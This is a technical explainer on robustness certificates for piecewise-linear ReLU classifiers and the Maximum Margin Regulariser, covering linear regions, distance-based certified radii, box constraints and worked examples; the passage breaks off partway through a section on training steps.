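# Maximum margin regularisers and linear-region robustness certificates for piecewise-linear classifiers

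## What is a linear region, and what does it mean to certify a prediction?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The network alternates between affine maps, which multiply by a weight matrix and add an offset, and a nonlinear function. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, $\sigma(t)=\max\{0,t\}$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear. This means that the input space is divided into polytopes (regions with flat sides), and the network is an affine function on each polytope.

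A maximum margin regulariser is a term in the training objective that penalises the network when a training point lies close to the edge of its polytope or to the border between two classes. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) proposed one for ReLU networks in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, aiming to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change the prediction.

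### Adversarial examples and the robustness radius

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that a network misclassifies although it differs by a barely visible change from one the network classifies correctly. They found such an input for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They altered assorted photographs so slightly that the copies look like the originals, yet the image classifier AlexNet labelled every copy an ostrich. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read but left accuracy at 51%.

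*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to linearity. If a linear score $\langle w,x\rangle$ has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. No input moves by more than $\epsilon$, but the increase in the score grows with $n$, which is large for images. A change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to alter the prediction of GoogLeNet, another image classifier.

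How far is an input from its nearest adversarial example? Write $f_1,\dots,f_K$ for the class scores and $c$ for the class that the network predicts at $x$. The robustness radius is the optimal value of

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathbb{R}^d}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{l\neq c} f_l(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_c(x+\delta),\qquad x+\delta\in C .$$

The first constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as $c$. The second keeps the perturbed input in the valid set $C$, which for images is $[0,1]^d$ because pixel values are bounded. A method that ignores the second constraint searches over a larger set of perturbations, so the minimum it finds is at most the true one. A guarantee computed this way therefore still holds when the constraint is imposed, though it may understate the classifier's robustness.

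The subscript $p$ names the norm used to measure the size of a perturbation. Suppose an image has three pixels and $\delta=(0.3,\,-0.4,\,0)$. The $l_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 0.7. The $l_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$. The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, 0.4. Limits in different norms can't be compared directly. An $l_\infty$ limit of 0.1 on an MNIST image lets an attacker shift all 784 pixels by 0.1, and that perturbation has an $l_2$ norm of $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. Croce and colleagues test their MNIST networks at 0.1 in $l_\infty$ and at 0.3 in $l_2$. Although 0.3 is the larger number, the $l_2$ limit allows much smaller changes per pixel if the attacker wants to change many pixels.

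### What attacks and certificates establish

An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the class. If it finds one of size $r$, the robustness radius is at most $r$. If it finds none, we learn little about the radius, because a better search might have succeeded. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concede that we can never be certain a given attack has found the worst case. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one major conference before its review period had ended.

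A certificate is a proof that no perturbation smaller than some $r$ changes the predicted class. This $r$, called the certified radius, is a lower bound on the robustness radius. The proof covers every attack within this radius, including those not yet invented. It does not show that the prediction is correct, since a network can give the same wrong answer throughout a large certified ball.

To compare whole networks, researchers usually fix a perturbation size $\epsilon$ and measure error on a test set. The robust test error is the share of test points that the network misclassifies when an attacker can perturb each one by up to $\epsilon$. Attacks give a lower bound on it, called the attack error. Verifiers, the programs that search for certificates, give an upper bound called the certified error, which is the share of points for which no verifier could prove that the prediction is correct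 and stable. For example, if a network misclassifies 20 of 1,000 test images without any perturbation, attacks succeed on another 40, a verifier certifies 900, and 40 remain undecided, then the attack error is 6%, the certified error is 10%, and the robust test error lies between them.

The vocabulary of bounds is a trap here, because a lower bound on the radius turns into an upper bound on the error.

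| Quantity | What attacks give | What certificates give |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius of one input | upper bound | lower bound (certified radius) |
| Robust test error of a network | lower bound (attack error, "LB") | upper bound (certified error, "UB") |

The paper by Croce and colleagues contains both usages. Its main results list "LB" and "UB" for errors, where smaller is better, and its later experiments report "lower bounds" on the size of the minimal perturbation, where larger is better.

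### Why nobody computes the radius exactly for every input

Exact computation is NP-hard for ReLU networks: no algorithm can do it for every network in polynomial time unless P = NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved the underlying hardness result by building logic out of ReLUs. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. With terms $q_1,q_2,q_3$ equal to 0 or 1, the expression

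$$y = 1-\max\{0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\}$$

is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise, and it needs a single ReLU. Add up the outputs for $n$ clauses and the sum reaches $n$ only when one assignment satisfies them all. A few more ReLUs force each continuous input to stay very near 0 or 1. Anyone who could quickly decide which outputs such a network can produce could then quickly solve 3-SAT.

An adversarial example is a short proof that an input is not robust, since one pass through the network confirms it. But robustness has no short proof in general, so theorists classify verification as coNP-hard. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that several forms of the verification problem are coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

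Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, for any input set that contains an open set. Approximation is also hard in the $l_1$ norm. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ of the true one, where $n$ is the number of neurons.

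Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the hard cases do not all depend on finely tuned weights. The worst cases remain hard after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ to every weight and offset, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. The theorem concerns the worst networks an adversary could choose, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

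The minimisation is difficult because of the number of cases. Each ReLU is either on (positive input) or off, so $N$ of them allow up to $2^N$ patterns. For any one pattern, the minimisation becomes convex and tractable. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) observe in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* that solving it on every region and keeping the smallest answer would give the exact radius, but that there are far too many regions to visit. Describing the region that contains $x$, however, takes little computation.

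### The affine function around an input

Let the network have $L$ hidden layers, with weight matrices $W^{(k)}$ and offsets $b^{(k)}$. Write $f^{(k)}(x)$ for the values in layer $k$ before the ReLU. Then $f^{(1)}(x)=W^{(1)}x+b^{(1)}$, and each later layer is

$$f^{(k)}(x)=W^{(k)}\,\sigma\big(f^{(k-1)}(x)\big)+b^{(k)} .$$

The last of these, $f^{(L+1)}$, is the vector of class scores. Run $x$ through the network once and note which ReLUs are on. For each hidden layer, put this record into a diagonal matrix $\Sigma^{(k)}(x)$ with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. At $x$, multiplying by $\Sigma^{(k)}(x)$ has exactly the same effect as applying the ReLUs, so the nonlinear function drops out and only matrix products remain. Multiplying through gives

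$$f^{(k)}(x)=V^{(k)}x+a^{(k)},$$

where $V^{(1)}=W^{(1)}$, $a^{(1)}=b^{(1)}$, and for later layers

$$V^{(k)}=W^{(k)}\Sigma^{(k-1)}(x)\,V^{(k-1)},\qquad a^{(k)}=W^{(k)}\Sigma^{(k-1)}(x)\,a^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)} .$$

The same $V$ and $a$ hold for any other input $z$ that produces the same on/off pattern. The set of such inputs, together with its boundary, is the linear region $Q(x)$.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes makes this concrete. Let the hidden units receive $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1+x_2-1$, and let the class scores be $2h_1$ and $3h_2+0.5$, where $h_1,h_2$ are the values after the ReLUs. At $x=(0.6,\,0.2)$ the hidden units receive 0.4 and $-0.2$. The first is on and the second is off, so

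$$V^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the network predicts the first class. The affine formula, which is correct at and around $x$, still gives 0.8 and 0.5 at $z=(0.9,\,0.5)$. But at $z$ the second hidden unit receives 0.4 and switches on, so the true second score is $3\times0.4+0.5=1.7$ and the network predicts the second class.

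### The region as an intersection of half-spaces

In the example, $Q(x)$ consists of the points with $z_1-z_2\ge0$ and $z_1+z_2\le1$. Each hidden unit contributes one inequality, and each inequality cuts the plane along a line. The general case has the same form. Let $s_i^{(l)}$ be $+1$ if unit $i$ of layer $l$ is on at $x$ and $-1$ if it is off, and let $V_i^{(l)}$ be the corresponding row of $V^{(l)}$. Then

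$$Q(x)=\bigcap_{l=1}^{L}\ \bigcap_{i=1}^{n_l}\Big\{z\in\mathbb{R}^d:\ s_i^{(l)}\big(\langle V_i^{(l)},z\rangle+a_i^{(l)}\big)\ge0\Big\},$$

where $n_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$. This is an intersection of $N=\sum_l n_l$ half-spaces, one per hidden unit, and so it is a convex polytope. It may stretch to infinity, and some of the half-spaces may be redundant.

The row $V_i^{(3)}$ describes a third-layer unit correctly only while the units in the first two layers keep their states. The inequalities for those units are part of the same intersection, so the row is correct throughout $Q(x)$. An input exactly on a boundary belongs to more than one region, but such inputs have zero total volume and are ignored in the theory.

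Inside $Q(x)$, the border between class $c$ and class $s$ is also a hyperplane, where the two affine scores are equal. All the boundaries near $x$ that could affect the prediction are therefore hyperplanes with known coefficients, and the certificate is computed from the distances to them. Croce and colleagues note that a forward pass can produce every $V^{(k)}$ and $a^{(k)}$ with little extra computation. Memory is the practical limit, since storing the matrices for all $N$ units takes space proportional to $N$ times the input dimension. For their attack on networks with more than 2.5 million neurons, Croce, Rauber and Hein computed only the matrices' products with vectors, which avoided storing the matrices.

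### Which layers fit

Convolutions, average pooling, residual connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one) and batch normalisation after training are affine, so they change $V$ and $a$ but add no half-spaces. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of returning zero, so the only change is that this slope replaces the 0 on the diagonal of $\Sigma$.

Max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in a small group, also fits, but its pattern records which entry is largest instead of which units are on or off. The layer stays affine while that entry stays the largest. This condition adds one half-space for each other entry in the group, where the largest entry's affine expression is at least as large as the other entry's.

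The construction does not apply to networks with sigmoid or tanh units. The graphs of these functions curve everywhere, so such a network is not exactly affine on any region.

### Adversarial training and two verifiers

Three methods by other researchers recur in the experiments on MMR, the regulariser of Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein.

Adversarial training (AT) trains the network on perturbed inputs instead of the originals. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a perturbation of each training input that gives a high loss. It repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then projects the result back into the allowed ball. Training then updates the network's weights to lower the loss at the point PGD found. This makes the network harder to attack but doesn't certify its predictions.

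The KW method, after Wong and Kolter, is both a verifier and a training method. It first computes lower and upper bounds on the input of each ReLU. Where these have opposite signs, it replaces the graph of the ReLU with the triangle that encloses it, which enlarges the set of reachable outputs and makes it convex. If no point in this larger set changes the class, no allowed perturbation does. The method therefore never certifies a vulnerable input, though it may reject a robust one. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network bounds the outputs in the larger set, and this takes little enough computation that the bound can be optimised during training. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network with a certified error of 5.8% for $l_\infty$ perturbations of size up to 0.1.

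The MIP verifier makes no such approximation. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) encode the network as linear constraints plus one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could switch under the allowed perturbations. Stable ReLUs, whose inputs keep the same sign under all those perturbations, need no such variable, so they make verification faster. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial example for an input or proves that none exists. They used it to show that an MNIST classifier had an exact robust test error of 4.38% at an $l_\infty$ size of 0.1. If the solver runs out of time on a point, that point stays undecided and counts towards the certified error unless another verifier can certify it.

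## How does the region around a point give a robustness certificate?

The certificate of Croce and colleagues compares two distances from $x$, both computed with the same formula: the distance to the nearest hyperplane on which another class ties with the predicted one, and the distance to the boundary of $Q(x)$.

### The distance from a point to a hyperplane

Let $H$ be the hyperplane of points $z$ with $\langle w,z\rangle+b=0$, where $w$ is not zero. A perturbation $\delta$ carries $x$ onto $H$ exactly when

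$$\langle w,\delta\rangle=-(\langle w,x\rangle+b).$$

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so the task is to find the smallest $\delta$ that has this inner product with $w$. Hölder's inequality limits how large an inner product a small perturbation can have:

$$|\langle w,\delta\rangle|\ \le\ \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p\qquad\text{whenever}\quad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

The $l_q$ norm in this inequality is the dual of the $l_p$ norm. The $l_2$ norm is its own dual, so for $p=2$ this is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The dual of $l_\infty$ is $l_1$, and for $p=\infty$ the inequality holds because each term $w_i\delta_i$ is at most $|w_i|\|\delta\|_\infty$, and summing these bounds gives $\|w\|_1\|\delta\|_\infty$.

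Dividing by $\|w\|_q$ shows that no perturbation smaller than $|\langle w,x\rangle+b|/\|w\|_q$ reaches the hyperplane. One perturbation of exactly this size does reach it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the explicit solution, which it credits to Melachrinoudis (1997). If $\rho$ stands for the ratio just given, the solution is

$$\delta_i=-\rho\;\mathrm{sgn}(\langle w,x\rangle+b)\;\frac{\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,|w_i|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{\,q-1}} .$$

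For $l_2$ this is a step straight along $w$. For $l_\infty$ the exponent $q-1$ is zero, so every coordinate with a nonzero weight moves by the same amount, as in the attack on linear scores that Goodfellow and colleagues described. For $l_1$, taking the limit, the whole change can go to one coordinate with the largest weight. The distance is therefore

$$\mathrm{dist}_p(x,H)=\frac{|\langle w,x\rangle+b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

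The numerator measures how far the affine expression is from zero at $x$, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can change it.

### Region distance and decision distance

The region distance is the smallest of the distances to the hyperplanes on which the hidden units' inputs are zero:

$$d_B(x)=\min_{l=1,\dots,L}\ \min_{i=1,\dots,n_l}\ \frac{\big|\langle V_i^{(l)},x\rangle+a_i^{(l)}\big|}{\big\|V_i^{(l)}\big\|_q}.$$

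The numerators are the absolute values of the units' inputs, which the forward pass has already computed. If a row $V_i^{(l)}$ is zero, that unit's input is constant throughout the region, so the unit has no boundary there and drops out of the minimum.

This minimum equals the distance from $x$ to the boundary of the polytope $Q(x)$, even though each face is only a piece of its hyperplane and the hyperplane's nearest point to $x$ may lie off the face. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) explain why in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*. The distance to a hyperplane is never more than the distance to the face it contains, so the minimum can't exceed the distance to the boundary. It can't be smaller either, because the line segment from $x$ to the nearest point of the closest hyperplane crosses no other hyperplane, since all the others are at least as far away, and so it ends on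 the boundary of $Q(x)$.

The decision distance uses the class scores instead of the hidden units. With $c$ the predicted class,

$$d_D(x)=\min_{s\neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\big\|V_c^{(L+1)}-V_s^{(L+1)}\big\|_q}.$$

Each term is the distance from $x$ to the hyperplane on which the affine scores of classes $c$ and $s$ are equal. If two classes have identical rows, the gap between their scores is constant in the region, and the distance counts as infinite. For training, Croce and colleagues replace $c$ with the true class and use a signed version, which is negative when the network misclassifies $x$.

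### The two-case theorem

Let $r_p(x)$ be the robustness radius, and suppose for now that the perturbed input can be any point of $\mathbb{R}^d$. Croce and colleagues prove the following.

1. If $d_B(x)<d_D(x)$, then $r_p(x)\ge d_B(x)$, so the region distance is a certified radius.
2. If $d_D(x)\le d_B(x)$, then $r_p(x)=d_D(x)$, so the decision distance is the exact robustness radius.

To prove this, take any input $z$ that is closer to $x$ than both distances. It must lie in $Q(x)$, because the straight line from $x$ to a point outside the region has to cross the boundary, and every boundary point is at least $d_B(x)$ away. The affine formula therefore gives the network's true scores at $z$. For every rival class $s$,

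$$f_c(z)-f_s(z)\ \ge\ f_c(x)-f_s(x)-\big\|V_c^{(L+1)}-V_s^{(L+1)}\big\|_q\,\|z-x\|_p\ >\ 0 .$$

The first step applies Hölder's inequality to the change in the score gap, and the second holds because $\|z-x\|_p < d_D(x)$. The network therefore still predicts $c$ at $z$, so $r_p(x)$ is at least the smaller of the two distances. This proves the first case and gives the lower bound for the second.

For the matching upper bound, suppose $d_D(x)\le d_B(x)$ and let $z^*$ be the nearest point on the nearest decision hyperplane, at distance $d_D(x)$ from $x$. The region $Q(x)$ contains the entire ball of radius $d_B(x)$ around $x$, so it contains $z^*$, possibly on its edge. The scores that define the hyperplane are correct only on $Q(x)$, but because $z^*$ lies there, the network gives the two classes equal scores at $z^*$. A tie is enough to meet the definition of the robustness radius, so $r_p(x)$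 is at most $d_D(x)$, and the two bounds coincide. No point in another region can be closer, because every such point is at least $d_B(x)$ from $x$.

When $d_D(x)$ is the larger distance, it can be badly wrong as an estimate of robustness. Suppose a classifier with one input $z$ always gives the first class a score of 1 and gives the second a score of $3\,\sigma(z-0.5)$. At $x=0$ the only hidden unit is off and both scores are constant, so $d_D$ is infinite. But the unit switches on at $z=0.5$, and the two scores are equal at about $z=0.83$. The theorem certifies a radius of 0.5, which is correct.

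Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, derived the same lower bound for the $l_2$ norm and called it the simplex certificate. They argue that the nearest adversarial example is at least $d_D$ away if it lies inside the region and at least $d_B$ away if it lies outside. Since its location isn't known in advance, the smaller of the two distances is a safe lower bound. They also stress that the bound has a closed form and is differentiable for networks of any depth.

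An earlier theorem leads to the same place. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved that a classifier with continuously differentiable scores keeps its prediction for all perturbations up to size

$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\ \min_{s\neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_s(y)\|_q}\ ,\ R\ \right\}.$$

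The formula divides the score gap at $x$ by the steepest slope of that gap anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ around $x$. The result is valid only up to $R$, because the slope may be steeper outside the ball. For a ReLU network, setting $R=d_B(x)$ keeps the ball inside one linear region, so the slope is the same throughout and the expression in braces becomes the smaller of $d_D(x)$ and $d_B(x)$. A larger $R$ might give a larger certified radius, but it requires a bound on the slopes in every region the ball touches. Hein and Andriushchenko computed such bounds for one hidden layer and found that the amount of computation grows rapidly with depth.

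### A network with two hidden units

Let two hidden units receive

$$h_1=3x_1+4x_2-2,\qquad h_2=4x_1-3x_2+2,$$

and let the class scores be $A=\sigma(h_1)$ and $B=\sigma(h_2)$. At $x=(1,1)$ the units receive 5 and 3. Both are on, so the scores are also 5 and 3, and the network predicts class A. In this region the score gap is $A-B=h_1-h_2=-x_1+7x_2-4$, which equals 2 at $x$.

In the $l_2$ norm, both hidden units have weight vectors of length 5, so the two region boundaries are $5/5=1$ and $3/5=0.6$ away, and $d_B=0.6$. The score gap has slope $(-1,7)$, of length $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$, so $d_D=2/\sqrt{50}\approx0.283$. Since $d_D<d_B$, the theorem gives 0.283 as the exact robustness radius. The nearest decision point is $(1.04,\,0.72)$, where both units have input 4 and the scores tie.

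Adding 4 to score A doesn't change the hidden units, so $d_B$ is still 0.6. The score gap at $x$ rises from 2 to 6 while its slope stays the same, so $d_D$ becomes $6/7.07=0.849$. The decision distance now exceeds the region distance, so the theorem certifies only 0.6.

For $l_\infty$, the numerators stay the same and the denominators become $l_1$ norms: 7 for each hidden unit and 8 for the score gap.

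| Norm | Distance to $h_1=0$ | Distance to $h_2=0$ | $d_B$ | $d_D$, original scores | $d_D$, 4 added to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_2$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.283 (exact radius) | 0.849 (certified radius 0.6) |
| $l_\infty$ | 0.714 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.25 (exact radius) | 0.75 (certified radius 0.429) |

This network is small enough to find the true radius in the modified case by hand. The second unit switches off at the boundary at distance 0.6. Beyond it, B is zero and A is at least 4, so crossing it takes an attacker further from changing the classification. The other boundary is at distance 1. The true $l_2$ radius is therefore 0.849, attained at $(1.12,\,0.16)$, which lies inside $Q(x)$. The certificate is almost a third smaller because it is limited by the boundary at 0.6, even though crossing that boundary doesn't help an attacker.

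In $l_\infty$ the true radius is also the decision distance, 0.75. A ball of that radius crosses both region boundaries. In the small part of the ball where the first unit is off, A equals 4 and B is at most 2.6, so the class doesn't change there either.

### Keeping the perturbed input inside the box

The distances so far do not include the limits on pixel values. They are still valid lower bounds, but the distance in the second case of the theorem is no longer exact if the nearest point on the decision boundary is not a valid image.

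The remedy is to measure the distance to each hyperplane within the box:

$$\min_{z}\ \|z-x\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,z\rangle+b=0,\quad z\in[0,1]^d .$$

The theorem holds for valid images when these distances replace the old ones. The proof is nearly the same. Every point on the straight line between two valid images is also a valid image, so any point where the line crosses a region boundary lies in the box.

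The new problem is convex but has no closed-form solution. Suppose the two units above take two pixel values as input, so that $x=(1,1)$ is a corner of the box. With the original scores, the nearest decision point was $(1.04,\,0.72)$, which is outside the box because its first coordinate exceeds 1. Reducing that coordinate to 1 is not enough, because class A still has a slightly higher score at $(1,\,0.72)$. The second coordinate also has to drop to about 0.714, which increases the distance from $x$ from 0.283 to 0.286.

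Hein and Andriushchenko showed how to solve the problem exactly for $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$. Its dual, an equivalent problem with unknowns for the constraints instead of the pixels, reduces to a search for a single number. For $l_2$, choose the signs of $w$ and $b$ so that $\langle w,x\rangle+b$ is positive. The solution then moves each pixel by $-\lambda w_i$, or as far as the box allows, and only $\lambda\ge0$ is unknown. As $\lambda$ grows, the affine expression falls towards zero and pixels stop one after another at 0 or 1. Sorting the values of $\lambda$ at which they stop gives intervals on which the expression is linear in $\lambda$. It remains to find the interval where the expression reaches zero and solve one linear equation. For $l_\infty$, the unknown is a common step size for all pixels, again limited by the box. For $l_1$, the method pushes the pixel with the largest weight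 to its limit, then the next largest, until it reaches the hyperplane. Sorting dominates the running time, which is of order $d\log d$ for $d$ pixels.

Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019) solve the same kind of problem iteratively in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*. They start from the closed-form solution, clip the coordinates that fall outside the box, hold those fixed, and solve again for the rest. The calculation for $(1,\,0.714)$ is one round of this. They report that five rounds are usually enough.

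Some hyperplanes miss the box, so no valid image lies on them and they can be left out of the minimum. Jordan and colleagues test for this by computing the smallest and largest values of $\langle w,z\rangle+b$ on the box, which needs one pass over the coordinates, and checking whether zero lies between them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use the same box-constrained projection in an attack and note that, except for shallow networks, it takes much less computation than the passes through the network.

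Even so, a network with a thousand hidden units would need a thousand of these solutions per image. Croce and colleagues can avoid most of them because the box constraint can only increase a distance. They compute all the closed-form distances first, then solve the box-constrained problems in increasing order of those distances. Once the smallest box-constrained distance found so far is below the next closed-form distance, no remaining hyperplane can be closer, so the search stops.

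In the two-unit example, the closed-form distances to the region's hyperplanes are 0.6 and 1. The box constraints raise the first distance to 0.75, because the nearest point on that hyperplane inside the box is $(0.25,\,1)$. Since 0.75 is still below 1, the second distance doesn't need to be recomputed. With 4 added to score A, the certified radius rises from 0.6 to 0.75. On the networks that Croce and colleagues tested, the box constraints raised the certified radius by 20% on average. They note that the constraints can also turn a lower bound into an exact radius, when $d_B$ rises above $d_D$.

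### What the certificate assumes and what it ignores

Computing the certificate requires the network's weights. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) notes that the affine description is not unique on a region boundary. If the input lies exactly on one, $d_B$ is zero and the theorem gives no certificate. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Each calculation covers a single norm, so a radius computed for $l_\infty$ must be recomputed for $l_2$.

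The theorem as stated can give a misclassified input a positive certified radius. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) restates it using the true class and sets the robustness of a misclassified input to zero, which matches how certified error is counted.

The main weakness is that the theorem treats every region boundary as a place where the predicted class could change. The slopes of the scores may change at a boundary, but the scores themselves are continuous. If $d_B$ is strictly smaller than $d_D$, class $c$ is still ahead by a positive amount everywhere on the ball of radius $d_B$, and stays ahead for at least a short distance beyond it. The certified radius in this case is therefore always smaller than the true one, and the theorem does not show by how much.

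Jordan and colleagues describe the gap between the certificate and the robustness radius geometrically. The inputs that share the prediction at $x$ form a union of many polytopes, and the robustness radius is the radius of the largest ball around $x$ that fits inside this union. The certificate is the radius of the largest ball around $x$ that fits inside the part of a single polytope where the prediction is $c$. Closing the gap requires a search, rather than a formula, through the regions beyond boundaries that do not change the prediction.

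When $d_D$ exceeds $d_B$, the nearest point on the decision hyperplane may fall outside $Q(x)$, where the network's actual scores differ from those that define the hyperplane. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, show that another part of the same hyperplane may or may not then pass through both the region and the ball under test. Their verifier returns "unknown" in this case unless it finds an adversarial example elsewhere. If the nearest point falls inside $Q(x)$, as it did in the modified example, it is a genuine decision point and the true radius lies between $d_B$ and $d_D$.

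For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi give a second certificate that does not use region boundaries. They minimise the score gap at $x$ over all on/off patterns, including fractional patterns in which a unit is partly on, and divide the minimum by a bound on the slope that holds for all patterns. Allowing fractional patterns makes the minimisation convex. They do not extend the certificate to deeper networks because with more hidden layers the gap is no longer linear in the pattern and the optimisation becomes hard.

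Region boundaries also greatly outnumber decision hyperplanes. One network that Croce and colleagues tested on MNIST has 1,024 hidden units and ten classes, so $d_B$ is the smallest of up to 1,024 distances and $d_D$ the smallest of nine. If even one unit is close to switching, the certified radius is tiny. Liu and colleagues object that the polytopes are very small even for robust models, which makes the bounds trivial in practice. Croce and colleagues agree that ordinary training leaves regions too small for a meaningful guarantee, so they train the network to increase both distances.

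## How does the regulariser enlarge regions and margins during training?

The theorem's certified radius is the smaller of $d_B$ and $d_D$, so it is large only when both distances are large at the same input. The Maximum Margin Regulariser (MMR) of Croce and colleagues adds a penalty to the training loss whenever either distance is below a chosen threshold.

### Two hinge terms

Let $x$ be a training point with true class $y$. The signed decision distance is

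$$\overline{d_D}(x)=\min_{s\neq y}\ \frac{f_y(x)-f_s(x)}{\big\|V_y^{(L+1)}-V_s^{(L+1)}\big\|_q}.$$

The signed distance equals $d_D(x)$ when the network classifies $x$ correctly. When the network misclassifies $x$, some rival class has a higher score than $y$, so at least one numerator is negative, and therefore so is the minimum. The sign matters during training because an unsigned distance doesn't show which side of the decision hyperplane a point is on, so maximising it could push a misclassified point deeper into the wrong class.

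With two positive thresholds $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$, the regulariser is

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x)=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\overline{d_D}(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Each term is a hinge that falls linearly as the distance grows and stays at zero once the distance reaches the threshold. The region term lies between 0 and 1, because $d_B$ is never negative. The decision term has no upper limit. It equals 1 when the true class ties with its closest rival and exceeds 1 for every misclassified point, so MMR penalises these points whatever the thresholds. If both terms are zero, both distances have reached their thresholds, so the theorem certifies a radius of at least the smaller threshold.

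The two-unit network from the previous section has $d_B=0.6$ in the $l_2$ norm at $x=(1,1)$. Its decision distance is 0.283 with the original scores and 0.849 with 4 added to score A. Setting both thresholds to 1 gives these penalties:

| Scores | True class | $\overline{d_D}$ | Region term | Decision term | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | A | 0.283 | 0.4 | 0.717 | 1.117 |
| 4 added to A | A | 0.849 | 0.4 | 0.151 | 0.551 |
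| original | B | −0.283 | 0.4 | 1.283 | 1.683 |

The region term is the same in all three rows because it depends only on the hidden units. What matters is how far $x$ is from the point where a unit would switch, regardless of whether the unit is on or off at $x$.

The decision term resembles a large-margin loss that other researchers had proposed without deriving it from a robustness guarantee. The region term connects MMR to the certificate.

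### What a training step changes

Gradient descent changes the weights, and the hyperplanes move with them. Take a first-layer unit that is on at $x$, with weights $w$ and offset $b$. In the $l_2$ norm its boundary is at distance $d=(\langle w,x\rangle+b)/\|w\|_2$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial b}=\frac{1}{\|w\|_2},\qquad \frac{\partial d}{\partial w}=\frac{1}{\|w\|_2}\Big(x-d\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\Big)=\frac{z^*}{\|w\|_2},$$

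where $z^*$ is the point on the boundary closest to $x$. A step of size $\eta$ in this direction changes the unit's input at $z^*$ from zero to $\eta(\|z^*\|_2^2+1)/\|w\|_2$, which is positive. The unit is now on at $z^*$, so the boundary has moved past it. For a unit in a deeper layer, the row $V_i^{(l)}$ is a product of weight matrices, so the same gradient also changes the weights of the layers before it. The on/off patterns $\Sigma^{(k)}(x)$ count as constants in this calculation, since a small enough change in the weights doesn't alter them.

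Rescaling the weights can't reduce the penalty. Doubling a unit's weights and offset doubles both the numerator and the denominator of its distance, and the boundary doesn't move. The same holds for the decision distance when all class scores double.

The two terms can conflict because a hidden unit's weights affect both its own boundary and the class scores. In the two-unit network with its original scores and true class A, the nearest region boundary belongs to the second unit, which produces score B. The easiest way to move that boundary away from $x$ is to raise the unit's input at $x$, but this also raises score B and narrows class A's lead. The table shows the distances after one gradient step of size 1 on the hidden units' weights and offsets, with both thresholds at 1.

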